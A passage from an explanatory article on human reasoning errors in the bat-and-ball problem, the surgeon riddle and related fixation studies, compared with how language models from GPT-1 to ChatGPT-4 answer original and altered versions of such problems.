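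A warning leaves people free to decide that their own answer is fine, so in eight more experiments, with 7,766 participants, Meyer and Frederick told people that ten cents was not the answer. In five of these, some participants saw the hint beside the answer box from the start, and their success rates were 17 to 23 percentage points higher than those of participants who saw no hint. In the other three, people answered first, then saw the hint and could change their answer, which raised success rates by 16 to 22 points. Even with the hint, many participants still failed, and in some experiments most did.

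These results undercut Frederick's earlier claim that catching the error is nearly the same as solving the problem. People who avoid answering ten cents without help may mostly be those who can find the right answer. When a researcher tells everyone that the answer isn't ten cents, those who avoid it also include people who don't know what to do next. Meyer and Frederick divide those who first answer ten cents into the "careless", who switch to five cents when told they are wrong, and the "hopeless", who still can't or won't work out the answer. Lack of checking is a good explanation only for the careless group's errors.

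Two further versions, in which the prices were $110 and $100, included the correct answer. One asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5 before responding. The other told them that the answer was $5 and asked them to type the number 5 in the blank. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) reproduces the wording. *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* reports that 31% of 2,002 people answered the first version correctly, as did 77% of 1,001 people given the second. Some of the rest still typed the intuitive answer.

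The 23% who did not copy a number from the screen have attracted the most comment, but their responses are hard to interpret. Some were surely not reading. Marginal Revolution notes that nobody was paid for a correct answer and that some participants may have been joking, but doubts that this explains the result. In *A Bat and Ball made me Sad*, a forum discussion, one commenter thought that a result from this type of online survey should hardly change anyone's mind.

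The "consider" version is more informative. Even if 23% of people in these surveys paid no attention, that would explain only a third of the 69% who failed it. The others were shown the correct answer and asked to consider it, but still got the question wrong. Part of the improvement may come from being asked to consider any answer, not from seeing the number 5. A forum participant who writes as one of the researchers reports that asking people to consider 10 instead raised the success rate from 13% to 19%.

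### Close enough to pass

People who insist on ten cents might check their answer and wrongly conclude that it is correct. Meyer and Frederick mention respondents who reported that $1.00 and ten cents differ by $1.00. Nobody believes this when asked about the two prices on their own. Meyer and Frederick suggest that people check only roughly and accept an answer that looks about right. With ten cents, the total is exactly right and the difference is 90 cents, which is close to the required dollar.

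On this account, people should do better when the intuitive answer is further off. In an example from Frederick's 2005 paper, a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. Subtraction gives 24 cents for the bagel, which leaves 13 cents for the banana and makes it 11 cents cheaper than the bagel. The bagel actually costs 12 cents and the banana 25. Frederick reported that people miss this problem far less often than the bat-and-ball problem. Sinayev and Peters cite a later study in which 58% of people got problems of this kind wrong, so the difference may be smaller than Frederick implied.

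Meyer and Frederick tested the idea directly by reducing the price difference between the bat and the ball. According to *New results on the bat-and-ball problem*, people slowed down as the difference shrank, and the success rate rose from 14% to 57%. The algebra is the same whatever the difference, so at least some of the people who fail the standard version can solve it, and would if the wrong answer looked worse. This is better evidence for a lapse in checking than anything the warnings produced, but the lapse is that people accept an answer that seems roughly right, not that they fail to check it. This loose standard also explains why telling people to "be careful" helps so little, since those who have checked their answer and found it about right think they have already been careful.

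The result leaves 43% of people failing even with the most favourable prices. Some of them may simply lack the mathematics.

### Does the test measure reflection or arithmetic?

The main objection to the CRT is that its problems require calculation, so people who are good with numbers have an advantage whether or not they are reflective. In Frederick's own data, CRT scores correlated at 0.46 with scores on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and at 0.24 with scores on the verbal part.

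Sinayev and Peters tried to separate the two abilities by sorting answers into intuitive errors, other errors and correct answers. They measured reflection as the share of a person's answers that were not intuitive errors, and calculation as the share of the remaining answers that were correct. Suppose someone answers five problems and makes two intuitive errors and one other error. Three of the five answers were not intuitive errors, so the reflection score is 0.6. Two of those three were correct, so the calculation score is 0.67.

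They then tested which score predicted good judgement elsewhere. In the first of two studies, 1,413 Americans estimated the chances of various events in their lives. The researchers counted contradictions, such as rating a dentist visit for a filling as more likely than a dentist visit for any reason. The second study added real-money choices about risk and delay, and questions about people's finances. Numerical ability accounted for the CRT's power to predict these outcomes, and reflection did not improve the predictions.

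Sinayev and Peters present this as a refutation of researchers who, they claim, treat numerical ability as irrelevant. In a commentary on the paper, Pennycook and Ross (2016) point out how it attributes this view to others. The view does not fit Frederick well, since he wrote in 2005 that mathematical skill surely helps people on the test. The open question is whether the test measures anything besides mathematical skill.

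To settle this, Meyer and colleagues designed their 2024 study as an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree plan a test together. Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel had argued that the CRT was only a mathematics test, while Frederick and Kahneman had presented it as a test of reflection. Participants answered eight CRT problems and eight similarly difficult problems from a graduate school entrance exam that had no tempting wrong answer. Scores on the two sets were strongly correlated (0.75).

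The CRT was still better than the mathematics test at predicting people's beliefs about matters such as evolution and the paranormal, their choices involving risk or delay, and their answers to trick questions with little or no mathematics. For the trick questions, it explained 38% more of the variation between people than the mathematics test did. It was worse at predicting how well people did plain arithmetic. If the CRT were only a mathematics test, it should have had no advantage on the trick questions.

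The researchers also told people which problems they had missed and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight. People no longer had to spot their own mistakes, but the mathematics was as hard as before, so the new scores should be more like scores on an ordinary mathematics test. As expected, they predicted arithmetic better than the original scores had, and predicted less well both choices about risk and delay and answers to the trick questions. Their relation to people's beliefs stayed about the same.

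This is strong evidence that the CRT measures a tendency to question one's first answer as well as skill with numbers, especially because two of the five authors had argued the opposite. The authors concede that their strongest claims depend on a statistical correction for measurement error. The disagreement with Sinayev and Peters may also come partly from the outcomes each team chose, because estimating probabilities consistently is a numerical task.

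A high score does not reliably indicate reflection either. Byrd reports that when he and his colleagues had people think aloud, between about 20% and 80% of correct answers on reflection tests showed no sign of reflection, with the highest rates on the bat-and-ball problem. In an earlier study he describes, mathematical reflection tests were related to moral decisions in the same way as a mathematics test, but logic-based reflection tests were not. *Slower is not always better* uses response times to argue that reluctance to make an effort plays only a limited part in CRT errors.

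A person who answers "10 cents" may have been careless, may have checked the answer too loosely, or may not know how to set up the equation. A hint or a second chance can help tell these causes apart, but a score alone can't. The same is true of the scores researchers have since collected from language models.

### How this differs from missing a false detail

People who accept something that nearly fits get both the bat-and-ball problem and the Moses question wrong. Moses is enough like Noah, and the 90-cent difference that results from answering "10 cents" is close enough to a dollar. People do better when the mismatch is larger, as when Nixon replaces Moses or the problem uses a smaller price difference. To notice the error in the Moses question, people have to compare it with a story they remember, while in bat and ball they have to compare their own answer with a condition printed on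 the page.

The two errors also need different corrections. Someone who answers "two" already knows that the Ark was Noah's, and needs only to have the wrong name pointed out. Many people who are told that ten cents is wrong remain stuck, because they still have to work out the right price. For the same reason, a knowledge check works differently for the two questions. Researchers can ask who took the animals on the Ark, but the nearest equivalent for bat and ball is to ask for the difference between $1.00 and ten cents, which a person may answer correctly without being able to solve the problem.

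People who have never seen the bat-and-ball problem can get it wrong, but familiarity with it can cause the opposite mistake on a version without the trick, like the control De Neys and colleagues used. If the bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00, the ball costs ten cents. A person who gives "five cents" because they memorized it as the clever answer will be wrong.

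## What does the original surgeon riddle show about people?

The surgeon riddle also has a clever answer that people can memorize, and most people miss it when they first hear the riddle. In the original version, a car crash kills a father and injures his son, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "he's my son". The listener has to explain how this is possible. The riddle reached a wide American audience in the 1970s through the TV comedy *All in the Family*.

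The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but other answers also fit the text. The surgeon could be the dead man's husband, the boy's stepfather, or his biological father, if the dead man had adopted him. Researchers look for "the mother" because most children have a mother and a father, which makes it one of the most likely answers. A person who "fails" the riddle in their studies may have given a possible answer but missed a more obvious one.

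### How often people miss the mother

Deborah Belle, a psychologist at Boston University, became interested in the riddle when her ten-year-old granddaughter's only explanation was that there were two fathers. Belle and her student Mikaela Wapman gave it to 197 psychology students and to 103 children aged 7 to 17 at summer camps. According to BU Today's *BU Research* (2014), 14% of the students and 15% of the children said the surgeon was the mother. Others suggested that the surgeon was a robot or a ghost, or that the scene was a dream.

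In *I Can't Operate, that Boy Is my Son!*, Belle and colleagues (2021) reported on 152 students who had not heard the riddle before. Of these, 30% said that the surgeon could be a woman, and 36% suggested a second father in a same-sex marriage. Belle explained in an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that the researchers had asked every student for two solutions. If they had asked for only one, a student who solved the riddle with a stepfather would have had no reason to keep looking. Even when asked for two, most students didn't suggest the mother.

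*When a stereotype dumbfounds* (Morehouse, Kurdi and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest set of experiments, seven studies with 6,987 people. Its main results are based on the roughly 3,900 who had not met the riddle before. A response with several answers counted as "mother" if one of them was the mother.

| Study | People analysed | What the researchers varied | Share naming the mother |
|---|---|---|---|
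| 1 | 380 Americans online | The child in the car | Son 27.1%, daughter 40.5%, "child" 60.3% |
| 2 | 1,657 from a representative US sample | The child in the car | Son 18.1%, daughter 23.2%, "child" 37.0% |
| 3 | 715 online volunteers | Added "kid" as another neutral word | Son 18.0%, "child" 37.6%, "kid" 36.4% |
| 4 | 555 online volunteers | The job | Surgeon 14.7%, doctor 9.5%, paediatrician 25.4% |
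| 5 | 346 online volunteers | What the instructions called the text | "Riddle" 16.2%, "story" 12.4% |
| 6 | 160 people in India | The country | 34.4% |
| 7 | 122 Americans online | A mother, a daughter and a nurse | 16.4% named the father |

The second study gives the best estimate for Americans in general, which is lower than the first study's. Education made some difference, but even among people with at least a bachelor's degree, only 22% named the mother. The fifth study tested whether people think of the mother but reject her as too plain an answer for a riddle. If they did, calling the text a story should have helped, but it didn't.

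The rate in India was higher than in most of the American samples. Morehouse and colleagues attribute this to the participants being mostly young and highly educated, rather than to a weaker stereotype in India.

### Reading "surgeon" as a man

The usual explanation is that readers assume the surgeon is a man when they first read the word "surgeon", and then fail to give up that assumption when the story contradicts it.

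*Breaking Away From the Male Stereotype of a Specialist* (Kollmayer and colleagues, 2018) explains that readers first build a mental picture of the people and events, filling gaps in the text with what they already believe. The words "father" and "son" tell readers the sex of two characters, but the text doesn't specify the surgeon's, and many readers assume the surgeon is a man. They then picture a dead father and a living man who calls the boy his son, which seems contradictory.

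The riddle depends on readers assuming the surgeon is a man before they reach the last line. If they left the surgeon's sex open, that line would simply tell them the surgeon was a woman. Reynolds, Garnham and Oakhill (2006), in *Evidence of immediate activation of gender information from a social role name*, tested this with short stories that make sense only if the reader has not already assigned the wrong sex to a character. In their first experiment, the story confused people. In their second, people slowed down at the final clause, where the story clashes with the sex they had assumed. Their answers to a follow-up question showed that they didn't resolve the clash straight away by changing the character's sex. An earlier study by the same three researchers, *Are inferences from stereotyped role names to characters' gender made elaboratively?*, also found that readers make such guesses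 as they read, without waiting for later text to require them.

Reading times explain people's initial confusion better than they explain why people stay confused. Nobody hurried the participants in these riddle studies, and one person in the representative sample wrote that they had read the riddle slowly five or six times and still couldn't work it out. Finnegan and colleagues (2015), in *Social consensus feedback as a strategy to overcome spontaneous gender stereotypes*, describe such assumptions as very hard to overcome once made. One reason may be that rereading doesn't reveal the assumption. Someone who checks the bat-and-ball problem can find the condition they overlooked, but no sentence in the surgeon riddle calls the surgeon a man.

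People's answers suggest that many would change other details of the story before they would give up the assumption that the surgeon is a man. In the first study by Morehouse and colleagues, 47.4% of those who read the original version proposed another father, most often a stepfather or an adoptive father. Another 21.1% gave answers that made little sense, such as that the surgeon was the father's ghost, and 4.5% gave no answer.

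This failure differs from the Moses illusion. People who answer "two" to the Moses question don't report that anything is wrong with it. In the surgeon riddle, the question "How can this be?" draws attention to the contradiction, and people try to resolve it. Those who fail resemble people who learn that ten cents is the wrong price for the ball but still can't find the right one.

### Do the words "father" and "son" mislead people?

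Readers of the BU Today article objected that the riddle is full of male words, which may lead people to think of another man whatever they believe about surgeons. This would be an example of priming, in which one word makes related ideas come to mind more easily.

In the nurse version, a mother dies, her daughter goes to hospital, and a nurse refuses to treat the girl because she is the nurse's own daughter. Few people name the father as the nurse. Either a stereotype about nurses or the repeated female words could explain this result, so this version can't separate the two explanations. A better test keeps a job that people associate with men and puts a mother in the car. If the wording alone causes the error, people should still fail to name the father.

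Most people don't work out that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In *Who's the Surgeon?*, Floris, Cella and Borgna (2026) gave Italian versions of the riddle to 691 high-school students, each of whom saw one version. When the father died, 18.6% named the mother as the surgeon, whereas 91.4% named the father when the mother died. The paper also reports an earlier experiment by Stoeger and colleagues (2004), in which the figures for university students were 32% and 80%. But the Italian test still favours "father", because the child is a boy in both versions and *chirurgo*, the usual word for a surgeon, is grammatically masculine.

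*Can a Professor Be a Woman?* (Janowska-Widomska, Krawczyk and Maison, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. The researchers recruited 1,686 students in the United States and analysed the answers of the 1,233 who had not seen a similar riddle. In their version, a parent drives a child to a university interview. While the parent is still in the car, the child's phone rings, and a professor says "Good luck my son" or "Good luck my daughter". The researchers varied the parent, the child and the professor's subject, and asked participants for the first solution that came to mind.

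| In the car | Expected answer | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Father and son | The professor is the mother | 13.5% |
| Father and daughter | The professor is the mother | 20.4% |
| Mother and son | The professor is the father | 77.0% |
| Mother and daughter | The professor is the father | 68.9% |

In both the father-and-son and mother-and-daughter versions, the two people in the car are of one sex and the expected answer is a parent of the other. Priming alone would make the versions about equally hard, yet five times as many people solved the mother-and-daughter version. The child's sex did affect the results in the direction expected from priming, but only by seven or eight percentage points.

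Wording had larger effects in other experiments. In each of the first two studies by Morehouse and colleagues, replacing "son" with "child" at least doubled the share of people who named the mother. They considered whether "child" might simply remind people of mothers, and in their third study they found a slight association between the two words. But "kid" worked almost as well, so that association can't explain much of the improvement.

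Morehouse and colleagues also found that "daughter" helped people less than "child" in both studies. This is hard to explain by simple priming, because if male words hold people back, a female word should help at least as much as a neutral one. The researchers had not expected this result, and their experiments don't explain it.

The word used for the surgeon also affects how people answer. When Floris and colleagues replaced *chirurgo* with an Italian phrase meaning "person who operates", the share of students who named the mother rose from 18.6% to 37.6%. With *chirurg\**, a newer spelling that leaves off the gendered ending, it rose to 52.5%. The asterisk may have worked partly as a hint, since the researchers had suggested it might alert readers that the surgeon's gender was the key to the riddle.

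Wording therefore explains some of the difficulty, but people still imagine a man in the job much more readily than a woman. In the representative American sample, 63% of people still failed to identify the surgeon as the mother when the riddle used the neutral word "child".

### A stereotype about surgeons, or about people?

Floris and colleagues point out that their experiment can't separate two possible causes of that gap. People may associate surgery with men in particular, or they may tend to picture any unspecified person as a man.

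Some results suggest that the particular job matters little. About 64% of American paediatricians are women, but only 25.4% of participants thought the paediatrician in the riddle could be the mother. Women make up a larger share of doctors than of surgeons, but fewer people named the mother when the text said "doctor", though the difference was small enough to be chance. In versions about a professor, the professor's subject made no consistent difference, even though women earn about 80% of American doctorates in art history and 19% of those in physics.

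A general habit of picturing men can't explain the nurse version, though. With a mother and daughter in the car, 68.9% of the students in the professor study named the father, compared with 16.4% of people who read about a nurse. The samples and stories differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the job must have some influence. The evidence fits a broad association between men and high-status professions better than it fits beliefs about how many women work in each profession.

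### What the riddle does not measure

The riddle may not be a good test of sexism. Belle and colleagues found that, of the factors they checked, only being a woman predicted a higher chance of naming the mother. Identifying as a feminist or a liberal made no difference to students' answers, nor did reporting low levels of sexism, having had a mother with a job, or having had a female doctor.

Even that result has not held up well. In the first study by Morehouse and colleagues, men named the mother more often than women did, but in their much larger second study there was practically no difference. In the professor study, men again did better, by 21.3% to 14%. Liberals and conservatives in the representative American sample gave similar answers. Janowska-Widomska and colleagues also let participants donate part of a possible $50 prize to an organization that supports women in education, and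 the size of the donation was unrelated to their answers to the riddle.

One belief did help predict people's answers. Morehouse and colleagues asked whether men are naturally more suited to surgery, women are, or both are equally suited. People who chose men were 15% more likely to miss the mother than people who chose "equally". Estimates of how many surgeons are men did not predict who missed her. The researchers conclude that beliefs about men's and women's natures sustain the stereotype. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a single survey question, and the correlation can't show whether these beliefs cause the stereotype or result from it.

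A wrong answer reveals very little about the person who gives it. Among Americans with a close female relative who was a doctor or surgeon, 67.9% did not answer that the surgeon was the mother, even though they knew that a woman could do the job. The riddle shows that such knowledge may not come to mind when it is needed, but it doesn't show that a person lacks it or thinks that women shouldn't be surgeons.

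### The opposite mistake in language models

People who miss the mother in the original riddle assume that the surgeon is a man, which the text doesn't say. Language models that answer "the mother" to the altered version, as in the Mount Sinai tests, contradict the text, which explicitly says that the surgeon is the boy's father.

The stereotype that misleads people can't explain the models' errors on the altered version. A reader who assumed that surgeons are men would find that version easy, because the assumption agrees with the text. A model's correct answer to the original riddle also doesn't show that the model is free of the stereotype. Morehouse and colleagues left out people who had heard the riddle because they couldn't tell whether those people had worked out the answer or remembered it. In their first study, only 5.2% of the people who had heard the riddle and remembered its solution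 failed to name the mother. A model that has read the riddle many times should be compared with those people, not with the newcomers whose results researchers usually report.

Of the versions used in these human studies, those in which the mother dies or sits in the car most closely resemble the altered riddle. They too have a plain answer, and most people give it, but some participants suspected a trick. The Italian students spent about two minutes on the riddle whichever parent died, and Floris and colleagues suggest that those with the easy version were looking for a hidden difficulty. In the professor study, some students asked why the question was a riddle at all. About a quarter of the students didn't name the father, and their alternatives included time travel and a prank call.

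These results can't show whether people repeat a learned answer, because the participants had not learned one. None of the studies (Morehouse et al., Floris et al., Janowska-Widomska et al.) gave people a version that states outright that the surgeon or professor is the father. The fairest comparison with a model would give that version to people who already know the original. The professor study also included 453 people who had seen a similar riddle, and 28% of those who read about a father in the car still didn't give the mother as an answer. The article doesn't report how those who read about a mother in the car answered. Their answers would show whether knowing the riddle leads people to say "mother" even when the story rules her out.

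## Do people repeat a learned answer after the problem has changed?

Studies of the surgeon riddle mostly leave out people who already know it. Other research has tested people on altered versions of problems they had practised or seen before, which makes them more like a model that has read a riddle many times. In Abraham Luchins's classic 1942 experiment, many people who had practised a method kept using it when a simpler one would do, and many got stuck when it stopped working. This is called the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

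### Luchins's water jars

In each problem, Luchins asked people to measure out a certain amount of water using three jars of known sizes. In one practice problem the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target was 100. Filling the 127-unit jar, then using it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, leaves 100 units. People solved several more problems with the same steps and quickly got good at them.

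Later problems looked the same but had a shortcut.

| Jars | Target | Practised method | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 | None |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20 | 23 − 3 = 20 |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, which is wrong | 28 − 3 = 25 |

As Bilalić and McLeod (2014) recount, many people solved the 20-unit problem the long way. When only the short method worked, many gave up and called the problem impossible. According to the figures usually quoted, 64% of the people who had practised failed this last problem, compared with 5% of a control group who had not, so it was the practice that made the problem hard.

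Using the practised long method on the 20-unit problem is weak evidence of a failure, because the method gives the right amount and reusing it saves the effort of looking for another. The 25-unit problem is a better test, because the long method gives the wrong amount there.

Even there, the human error differed somewhat from that of a model that answers "the mother" to the altered surgeon riddle. The model gives the old solution as correct although the text rules it out. Luchins's participants did not claim that the long method produced 25 units. They apparently saw that it failed and wrongly concluded that nothing else would work. They also repeated a method, with new numbers each time, whereas the model repeats an answer.

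Luchins looked for conditions that would change the effect. According to Binz and Schulz (2021), he tried telling people to pay more attention. A follow-up paper, quoted by the experiment-software company Psychology Software Tools, describes the attempts to prevent or weaken the fixation as on the whole "quite ineffective". Warnings about the bat-and-ball problem were similarly ineffective. Both warnings told people to take care but not what to look for.

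### Chess players and the familiar move

The water jar problems test a habit that people acquired minutes earlier. Chess players have spent years learning standard ways to win, so they provide a test of older habits. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, found that when familiar features of a problem bring one idea to mind, that idea can block a better one. This can happen to experts in their own field as well as to people facing an unfamiliar kind of problem.

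*The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (2010) reports where expert players looked on the board. Their first idea drew their attention to information that fitted it and away from information that did not, even while they believed they were looking for alternatives. A player could therefore honestly report searching for a better move after spending much of that search on the squares that mattered to the first one. This may partly explain why general warnings do so little, since people who are fixated can think they are already searching widely.

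Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that chess players do not always repeat a familiar move. They tracked the eye movements of experts and novices on problems where the best move was in a different part of the board from the familiar one. When the familiar move was good but not the best, players who chose it kept looking at it, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked away from it. When the familiar move was a blunder, all of the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

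The chess players were much more likely to play a familiar move that was good enough than a familiar move that was plainly bad. This weakens the parallel with models, because answering "the mother" to the altered surgeon riddle is closer to the blunder that every expert avoided than to a second-best move. The comparison isn't exact, because a chess player can spot a blunder by working out the opponent's reply, while a reader can spot the conflict in the riddle only by paying attention to a few words. But the chess results show that people can drop a strong habit when there is a clear sign that it is wrong.

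### People who have seen the bat-and-ball problem before

The closest human parallel to a language model reciting a famous solution comes from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Psychologists recruit so many participants there that experienced workers may have seen the Cognitive Reflection Test several times. In *Upon Repeated Reflection*, Woike (2019) randomly assigned 1,966 American workers to one of four versions of the test's bat-and-ball problem.

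| Version | Correct answer | Share correct | Notable wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 cents | 43.5% | 10 cents, 53.2% |
| Trick removed: the bat simply costs $1.00 | 10 cents | 83.5% | 5 cents, 13.3% |
| Original, but asking for the price of the bat | 105 cents | 20.7% | 10 cents, 38.6%; 5 cents, 18.2% |
| Golden bat and ball: $5,000 together, $4,000 apart | $500 | 36.6% | $1,000, 57.8% |

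The version with the trick removed is the most revealing, because five cents is the standard answer to the original problem. It is not a natural slip in the altered version, where nothing in the text calls for dividing by two. The altered version is the same kind of problem as the control that De Neys and colleagues used, which 98% of people solved.

Woike's other results suggest that workers who answered five cents were recalling the answer, though some may have misread the question as the original and solved that one afresh. They were faster than those who answered correctly, and they had completed far more jobs on the site. Across the whole sample, experienced workers did better on the original and worse on the version with the trick removed.

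The 13.3% figure understates how often people who know the canonical answer make this mistake, because many of the workers did not know it. Woike assigned the versions at random, so about 43.5% of the people who saw the easy version would presumably have answered five cents to the original. If all the mistaken five-cent answers came from them, about three in ten people who could solve the original gave its answer to the easy version. This rough calculation from the published percentages gives a fairer comparison with a model that knows a riddle's answer.

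Three workers who saw the easy version told Woike that the question seemed to be missing the word "more", so they had noticed the change but taken it for a misprint. Woike does not say how they answered, but anyone who thinks a question is misprinted has a reason to answer the one they think the researcher intended. The reasoning model that treated the permanently infertile rabbits as only temporarily infertile made a similar correction.

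The version asking for the price of the bat produced far more errors. Well over half the workers gave a price for the ball instead. These answers came much faster than answers about the bat, which again suggests that workers were remembering them. But "bat" and "ball" are easy to confuse, and a worker who misread the word could get ten cents by the usual quick subtraction, without using memory. The five-cent answers are better evidence of memory, because the workers who gave them had more experience than those who correctly answered 105 cents. The difference in experience between workers who answered ten cents and those who answered 100 was too small to be reliable.

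### Learning the answer or learning the method

The evidence is mixed on whether people memorize the answer "five cents" or learn the method for finding it. Only people who have learned the method should be able to solve the problem when the numbers change.

Woike cites an early study by Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci (2014), who gave 100 Mechanical Turk workers both the original test and a reworded one with the same structure. Workers who had completed more research jobs scored higher on the original items (a correlation of 0.23) but not on the reworded ones (0.04). This suggests that the more experienced workers had memorized the answers rather than reasoned better.

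Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, tracked 14,053 workers, some of whom took the test as many as 25 times. Scores rose by an average of only 0.024 items out of three with each repetition. People who said they had seen the problems before did far better than those who said they had not, but this comparison is misleading because people who are good at the problems are also more likely to remember them.

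Most workers gave the same answer again. After an intuitive error, they made the same kind of error the next time in 87% of cases, and after a correct answer they were correct again in 95%. In one series of studies, workers who took the test twice spent about 43 seconds on it the first time and 27 the second. The small improvement in scores came almost entirely from people who kept spending time on the problems.

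Unlike Chandler's group, Meyer and colleagues found that the improvement carried over to altered versions. In one, a bat and a ball cost $110 together and the bat cost $98 more, so the ball cost $6. Of the workers who had taken the standard test in the previous series, 40% solved this problem, compared with 33% of the others. Frequent participants scored higher even on their first attempt, so some of this gap may reflect who comes back for more studies. But among people who had taken the standard test repeatedly, those who had improved on it also did better on the altered test than their first scores predicted. A study of 100 people could easily miss an effect this small.

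Woike's results are mixed. More than a third of workers solved the golden version, whose numbers they could not have memorized, so many of them must have known or worked out a method. In a second study, 700 workers took the original test and then an altered one. The altered lily-pad problem asked when the patch would cover a quarter of the lake, not half. On this problem, 189 people did worse than on the original and only six did better, and nearly a third of all responses answered the original question about half the lake. A quarter is slightly harder to work out than a half, but that doesn't explain why so many people answered for a half. They had worked on the original only minutes earlier, so this result resembles Luchins's.

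Learning from the famous problems did not make people suspicious of problems in general. In a third study, Woike told workers that four cuts divide a baguette into pieces 18 cm long, and asked how long the pieces would be with eight cuts. The correct answer is 10 cm. Four cuts make five pieces, so the baguette is 90 cm long, and eight cuts make nine pieces. Far more workers gave the tempting answer of 9 cm than the correct one, even after several other trick questions.

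An experiment by Raoelison and De Neys, which Woike describes, also suggests that practice with trick questions does not have to make people get easy ones wrong. They gave 62 people 110 problems, including 50 variants of the bat-and-ball problem, as well as other problems with the trick removed. Only 10 people learned to solve the tricky variants during the session, and another 14 solved them from the start, but people got 99% of the easy versions right. The numbers kept changing, so nobody could rely on a stored answer, and the mixture gave people a reason to read each problem. Woike's workers, by contrast, saw only one altered problem, and it kept the famous numbers, as is usually the case when researchers test a model on an altered riddle.

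### Children and new strategies

Fascendini and colleagues cite the psychologist Robert Siegler's 1996 book *Emerging Minds* for the claim that children make a related mistake, using a new strategy too widely before they learn where it fits. They also cite a study of riddles as evidence that children gradually learn to tell trick questions from straightforward ones, but that study supports a narrower conclusion.

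In *Stumped! Learning to think outside the box in 3-7-year old children*, Chu, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2025) gave 172 children nine "stumpers", riddles that describe a seemingly impossible situation. In one, a truck with its headlights off approaches a black cow on an unlit road with no moon, and the driver sees the cow from far away. The answer is that it is daytime. In another, the older of two firefighters is the younger one's brother, but the younger is not the older one's brother. The answer is that the younger firefighter is his sister, so this riddle relies on the same assumption as the surgeon riddle, that a person in such a job is a man.

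The riddles came in three sets of three, with similar solutions within each set. After each attempt, the children heard the intended answer. Their success rate rose from 10.5% on the first riddle of a set to 25.5% on the third. Their success rate on the first riddle also rose, from 7.6% in the first set to 14.4% in the last, although the solutions they had just heard no longer worked. This suggests that some children had learned to question how they first pictured a scene, as well as particular answers.

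All nine riddles had a trick, so the study could not show whether the children would look for one in a plain question. Success fell each time a new set began. The children may have tried the previous solution again, or they may just have found the new kind of riddle hard. Chu and colleagues did not count how many wrong answers repeated an earlier solution.

A task with objects gives better evidence of fixation in children. *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children* tested whether seeing a box used as a container makes it harder to think of using the box as a support. Six- and seven-year-olds were slower to find the new use after seeing the usual one demonstrated, but five-year-olds were not. The younger children may have been unaffected because they had weaker ideas about what a box is for. If so, a recent demonstration causes fixation only in someone who already has the relevant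 knowledge.

### Recent practice and long-past training

Luchins's water-jar experiment is a weaker parallel to language models' errors on altered riddles than it first seems, because his participants had practised their method immediately before the problem changed. A model that receives an altered riddle at the start of a conversation has had no such practice, having learned the original long before, in training. The nearest equivalent of the experiment would be to put several solved problems in the prompt, followed by one that needs a different method.

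The chess players and the Mechanical Turk workers are a closer comparison to a language model, because they had learned the familiar solutions before the study. Both groups show that people can become fixated on something they learned long before. But the experts dropped the familiar move when it was a blunder, and most workers solved a version of the bat-and-ball problem with the trick removed.

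People and models also differ in their prior exposure to these problems. Among the workers in Woike's third study who had seen the bat-and-ball problem before, only 5.3% had ever received feedback on their answer. Many had seen the question repeatedly without learning the solution. Of those who claimed to have memorized the answer, 37% got the problem wrong, so some had evidently memorized the intuitive error. When a famous riddle appears in a model's training data, the correct answer usually appears with it. Few people in these studies had comparable training, and a fair test would need participants who had read both the question and its solution many times.

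The best support for the parallel is that, in both people and models, greater familiarity goes with more errors on altered versions. Woike found this for experienced workers, and Fascendini and colleagues found that models did worse on the altered version of a riddle the better they could recite the original. But the workers' errors could also come from reading quickly. People paid by the job have a reason to do so, and those who have done thousands of jobs may have got into the habit.

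## Do language models make the errors these tests were built to catch?

The best models of 2022 made these errors more often than people do, and the best models of 2023 avoided most of them. Models in 2026 still often accept false premises, though most of the recent evidence comes from small or openly available models.

### People and models on the same new questions

Hagendorff and colleagues gave their 150 new CRT problems and 50 new distorted questions to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. In June 2023 they recruited 500 people online and gave each three of the CRT problems and one distorted question. They excluded 45 people who admitted using a language model or other outside help.

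| Who answered | CRT problems correct | Intuitive errors on the CRT | Distorted questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |

GPT-3 here means text-davinci-003, the version that came just before ChatGPT. The 26% figure for people comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, a longer manuscript of the study by the same three researchers.

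GPT-3 answered 72% of the distorted questions as if they were sound, compared with 64% for people. With only 50 questions, that gap could be due to chance. The researchers gave the models a knowledge check but describe none for people, so people may have missed some distortions because they didn't know the relevant fact. The gap on the CRT is much larger.

GPT-3 also made the same kind of error as people. The published percentages imply that intuitive errors made up 89% of people's wrong answers on the CRT and 84% of GPT-3's, but only 37% of ChatGPT-3.5's. ChatGPT-3.5's other mistakes included slips in its written calculations. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, which covered a wider set of classic reasoning tasks, likewise found that most of the models' wrong answers were not the typical human error. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of human-like errors, at 21.7%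 of its responses.

The smallest models seldom made intuitive errors, because they couldn't process the problems well enough to produce the intuitive answer. GPT-1, for example, answered "a lot" to the question about the cave filling with bats. Intuitive errors made up less than 5% of answers from the early models, 21% from a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and 70% to 90% from the largest versions. Two of the smaller models got 15% of the problems right, but almost all of these were of the "five machines, five widgets" type, where repeating the most frequent number in the question gives the correct answer.

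### Removing the misleading part

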